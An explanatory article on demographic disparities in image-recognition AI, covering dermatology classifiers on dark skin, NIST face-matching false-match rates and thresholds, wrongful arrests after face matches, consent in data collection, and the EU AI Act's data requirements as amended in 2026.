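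A model trained on equal numbers of photographs from two groups can still make more errors on one of them. The Pew Research Center trained several models to identify gender, each on as many pictures of women as of men. According to *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models*, every model was at least somewhat more accurate on one gender. The pictures may have differed in other ways, such as age or pose, or one group may have been harder to learn. Suppose one group's error rate is 10 divided by its number of photographs, and the other's is 40 divided by its number. With 500 photographs of each group, the error rates are 2% and 8%. With 200 of the first and 800 of the second, both rates are 5%.

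### Skin disease on dark skin

Skin cancer allows a cleaner test, because a biopsy gives a more reliable label than a person's judgement of a photograph. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) tested three existing classifiers on a new set of 656 photographs of skin conditions with biopsy results, about 200 of them from patients with the darkest skin. It used AUC to measure how well each classifier ranked malignant conditions above benign ones, with 0.50 being no better than guessing. All three had a lower AUC on the darkest skin than on the lightest, at 0.55 against 0.64, 0.50 against 0.61 and 0.57 against 0.72. With so few photographs, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1. The three classifiers were also tested on the same photographs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate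 studies would be.

Further training on the new photographs closed the gap between light and dark skin. This is better evidence that sampling is a cause than anything in the gender audits, because the errors changed when the researchers changed the data. It isn't conclusive, because the training and test photographs came from the same collection, and the classifiers may have learned some of its peculiarities.

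Labels were another likely cause. The dermatologists whom Daneshjou and colleagues tested also did worse on dark skin. Dermatologists label many training photographs by eye, and if they miss more cancers on dark skin, a classifier will learn to miss them as well. The remedy is to base the labels on biopsies, at least in doubtful cases.

### False matches between faces

A face-matching system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and reports a match if two lists are similar enough. Matching photographs of two different people is a false acceptance, which researchers in this field call a false match. Failing to match two photographs of one person is a false rejection. Labelling a face "male" or "female" is a different task, and *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) treats research on the two separately.

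The US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured both errors in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019). False rejection rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. False match rates often differed by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. On good-quality photographs from official applications, false matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. On US law-enforcement photographs, American Indians had the highest rates, according to a summary of the report reproduced in Explore AI Ethics (2019). Women had more false matches than men, but this difference was smaller than the difference between races.

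Some algorithms developed in China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, with low false-match rates. Every algorithm was tested on the same photographs, so image quality cannot fully explain the other algorithms' high rates, and East Asian faces can't be inherently hard to tell apart. Courthouse News quotes Patrick Grother, the report's lead author, calling the results "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data might produce fairer outcomes.

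Phillips, Jiang and colleagues had reported something similar years earlier in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*. They combined eight Western algorithms into one and five East Asian algorithms into another. At the strict settings that security applications need, the Western combination did better on Caucasian faces and the East Asian combination on East Asian faces.

Sampling is the most natural explanation for both results, but the country where a company works is only a proxy for its training data. Developers may also tune their systems on the kinds of faces they expect those systems to process. A direct test would be to train the same algorithm separately on two collections that differ only in whose faces they contain. The reversal also doesn't provide direct evidence about the higher rates for African faces.

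NIST's *FRTE Demographics* continues this work with a table, last updated on 5 March 2025, that shows how each algorithm's two error rates vary by age, sex and race. The 2019 results varied so much between algorithms that buyers should look up the specific algorithm used in the system they are considering.

### Why the cut-off matters so much

Some defenders of the technology consider the differences unimportant. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that large ratios can involve small numbers. In a collection of US police photographs, only four of 116 algorithms had a false-match rate above 1% for any group. In one example from NIST, the rate for Black men was 0.025%.

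That is reassuring for unlocking a phone, where the system compares one face with one other, and a stranger would succeed about once in 4,000 attempts. It is much less reassuring for a police search. If the system compares a face with 10,000 unrelated people from the same group and each comparison is independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.00025)^10,000 ≈ 92%

At a rate of 0.001%, the chance would be about 10%. Many police searches also return a ranked list of the closest faces, however low their scores. Someone therefore always ranks first, even if the culprit isn't in the collection, much as a classifier with no "none of these" option must assign a wolf to one of its categories.

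*The Critics Were Wrong*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, makes the stronger point that, at one threshold, seven of the top algorithms in NIST's tests had no difference in false match rates between white men, Black men, Asian men and white women. This shows that large gaps aren't inevitable. But the comparison leaves out Black and Asian women, for whom ITIF gives rates of up to 0.003% for several algorithms, compared with 0.001% for white men.

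The threshold also affects how large the gap appears. Suppose the similarity scores of unrelated pairs follow a bell curve in each group, and group B's curve is centered 1.4 standard deviations higher than group A's because the network separates group B's faces less well.

| Cut-off, in standard deviations above group A's average | False matches, group A | False matches, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
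| 2.0 | 2.3% | 27% | 12 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 1.0% | About 100 |

The network is the same in both rows, so a ratio means little without the threshold. A higher threshold for group B would equalise the false matches, but it would cause more false rejections in that group, and the system would have to know which group each person belongs to. Buolamwini and Gebru criticised the three companies that sold the gender classifiers for fixing the thresholds themselves, which prevented users from choosing their own balance between the two errors.

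### Arrests after a false match

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft he had not committed. A face-recognition search had matched a still from the shop's security video to an old driving-licence photograph of him. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a set of photographs, and the police held him for about 30 hours. In a 2024 settlement, the police agreed not to arrest people based on a face match alone. By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face matches.

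It is hard to say how much biased training data contributed to any one of these arrests. In Williams's case, the poor still and the huge collection of licence photographs may also have contributed. The contractor's choice was weaker evidence than it looked, because the software had already selected Williams for his resemblance to the thief. A witness who compares a blurred picture with the closest match among millions of faces may well accept a wrong match.

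Most of the people in the known cases are Black. A higher false-match rate could be one reason, but the number of searches also matters. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 US police departments that found African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and to be subjected to face recognition searches. If police run three times as many searches on one group, that group will have about three times as many false matches, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Better training data would not change that, but requiring police to have independent evidence before an arrest would protect people whatever the cause of the match.

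### Objections to collecting more faces

Where sampling is the cause, the obvious remedy is to photograph more people from the groups the sample lacks, but this can mean recruiting people who have little power to refuse. In 2019, the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors for Google had sought out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and offered them $5 gift cards for face scans meant to make a product fairer. Some workers said their managers had told them to hide what the scans were for. Google suspended the project.

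Consent and fair payment would answer this part of the objection. Buolamwini and Gebru used official portraits with permissive licences, so they didn't need to approach anyone, but publishing a portrait doesn't mean a politician has agreed to have a dermatologist grade her skin. They acknowledge that their paper doesn't deal with consent or redress.

A developer can also collect data only to measure a group's error rate, which takes far fewer people than training on the group. A few hundred volunteers can be enough to show that a skin classifier fails on dark skin. Without any such data, no one can tell whether it does. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that no one could measure a well-known melanoma classifier's accuracy on different types of skin without labels for skin type.

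Another objection concerns how the system is used. A group can be scarce in the training data and still be a frequent target of police searches, as Buolamwini and Gebru note. For that group, a more accurate system means fewer false matches but also more effective surveillance. Equalising error rates with a better sample does not answer the objection that the police should not search for faces at all. The case for wider data collection is much stronger in medicine, where patients with dark skin would benefit from a classifier that recognised their cancers.

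### What Article 10 requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop "high-risk" AI systems. This category includes uses listed in Annex III, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces, and certain products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as many medical devices. A dog classifier in a pet app is not high-risk, and neither is a face check that only confirms that a phone's user is its owner.

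Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers training data, validation data (for tuning the system) and testing data (for an independent check before release). All three must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose, according to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", so it describes a requirement for representative, error-free data that no developer could promise to meet.

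The data must also suit the people and place that the provider, the company responsible for the system, intends it to serve. For a skin-cancer classifier, these duties might apply as follows.

| Article 10 requires the provider to consider | Example |
|---|---|
| The origin of the data and the original purpose of collecting them | Clinics that photographed only suspicious moles |
| What the data are supposed to measure | Whether "malignant" means a biopsy result or a doctor's opinion |
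| Biases that could affect health, safety or rights | More missed cancers on dark skin |
| Gaps in the data and how to fill them | No photographs of patients over 80 |
| The geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting | Photographs from Helsinki for a service in Lisbon |

The duty also covers testing data, so a provider cannot satisfy it with a held-out test set from the same narrow source as the training data, the mistake that hid the dog classifier's errors. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". It also does not require each group's share of the data to equal its share of the population, so it seems to allow adding extra examples of rare groups.

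To find out whether a system misses more cancers in one ethnic group, a provider may need to record patients' ethnicity, which EU law treats as a special category of personal data. The Act permits this as an exception, when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The provider must also restrict access to the data, not pass them to others, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.

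### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirement for representative data without changing it. Lawmakers cited delays in producing technical standards and in setting up national authorities to enforce the rules.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as face searches | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
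| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could sell a face-matching system to private customers in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without meeting Article 10. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements for products where other EU safety laws give equal protection, so the duties for medical devices could still change.

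The rules on sensitive data moved from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a, which already applies, so providers can look for bias before the other duties begin. Article 4a also extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems and models, but doesn't require them to check for bias. The Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity. Mondaq reports that the EU's data-protection bodies raised concerns about this use of sensitive data in January 2026, and lawmakers restored the stricter wording, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

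As a separate safeguard against false matches, the Act bars anyone from acting on a remote face identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration and border control, and this exception covers cases like Williams's arrest. Even where the requirement applies, two people who look at the same close match may make the same mistake.

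### What an auditor can check

An outsider with access only to the finished programs can measure their errors by group, as *Gender Shades* did, but cannot establish why the errors occur.

Under the AI Act, an auditor with access to the provider's records could also trace where the data came from, recount the groups that have labels, check a sample of the labels and see whether the provider had looked for bias. She could compare the accuracy stated in the instructions for use with her own test results, although the Act requires providers to give accuracy for particular groups only "when appropriate". Providers may also use outside firms that certify data governance and dataset integrity, according to a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

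An auditor cannot prove from records alone that a sample is representative. The auditor also needs independent information about the people the system will be used on, such as a random sample of a clinic's patients. If the provider started from another company's pretrained model, the provider's records may contain little about the photographs used to train that model.

The privacy safeguards also make outside audits harder. A provider that recorded patients' ethnicity under Article 4a must not pass those data to other parties, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. An outside auditor who arrives a year later may find a report that the error rates are now equal, but no data to repeat the calculation with. She would have to recruit new volunteers, unless she had asked the provider to run her tests before it deleted the data.
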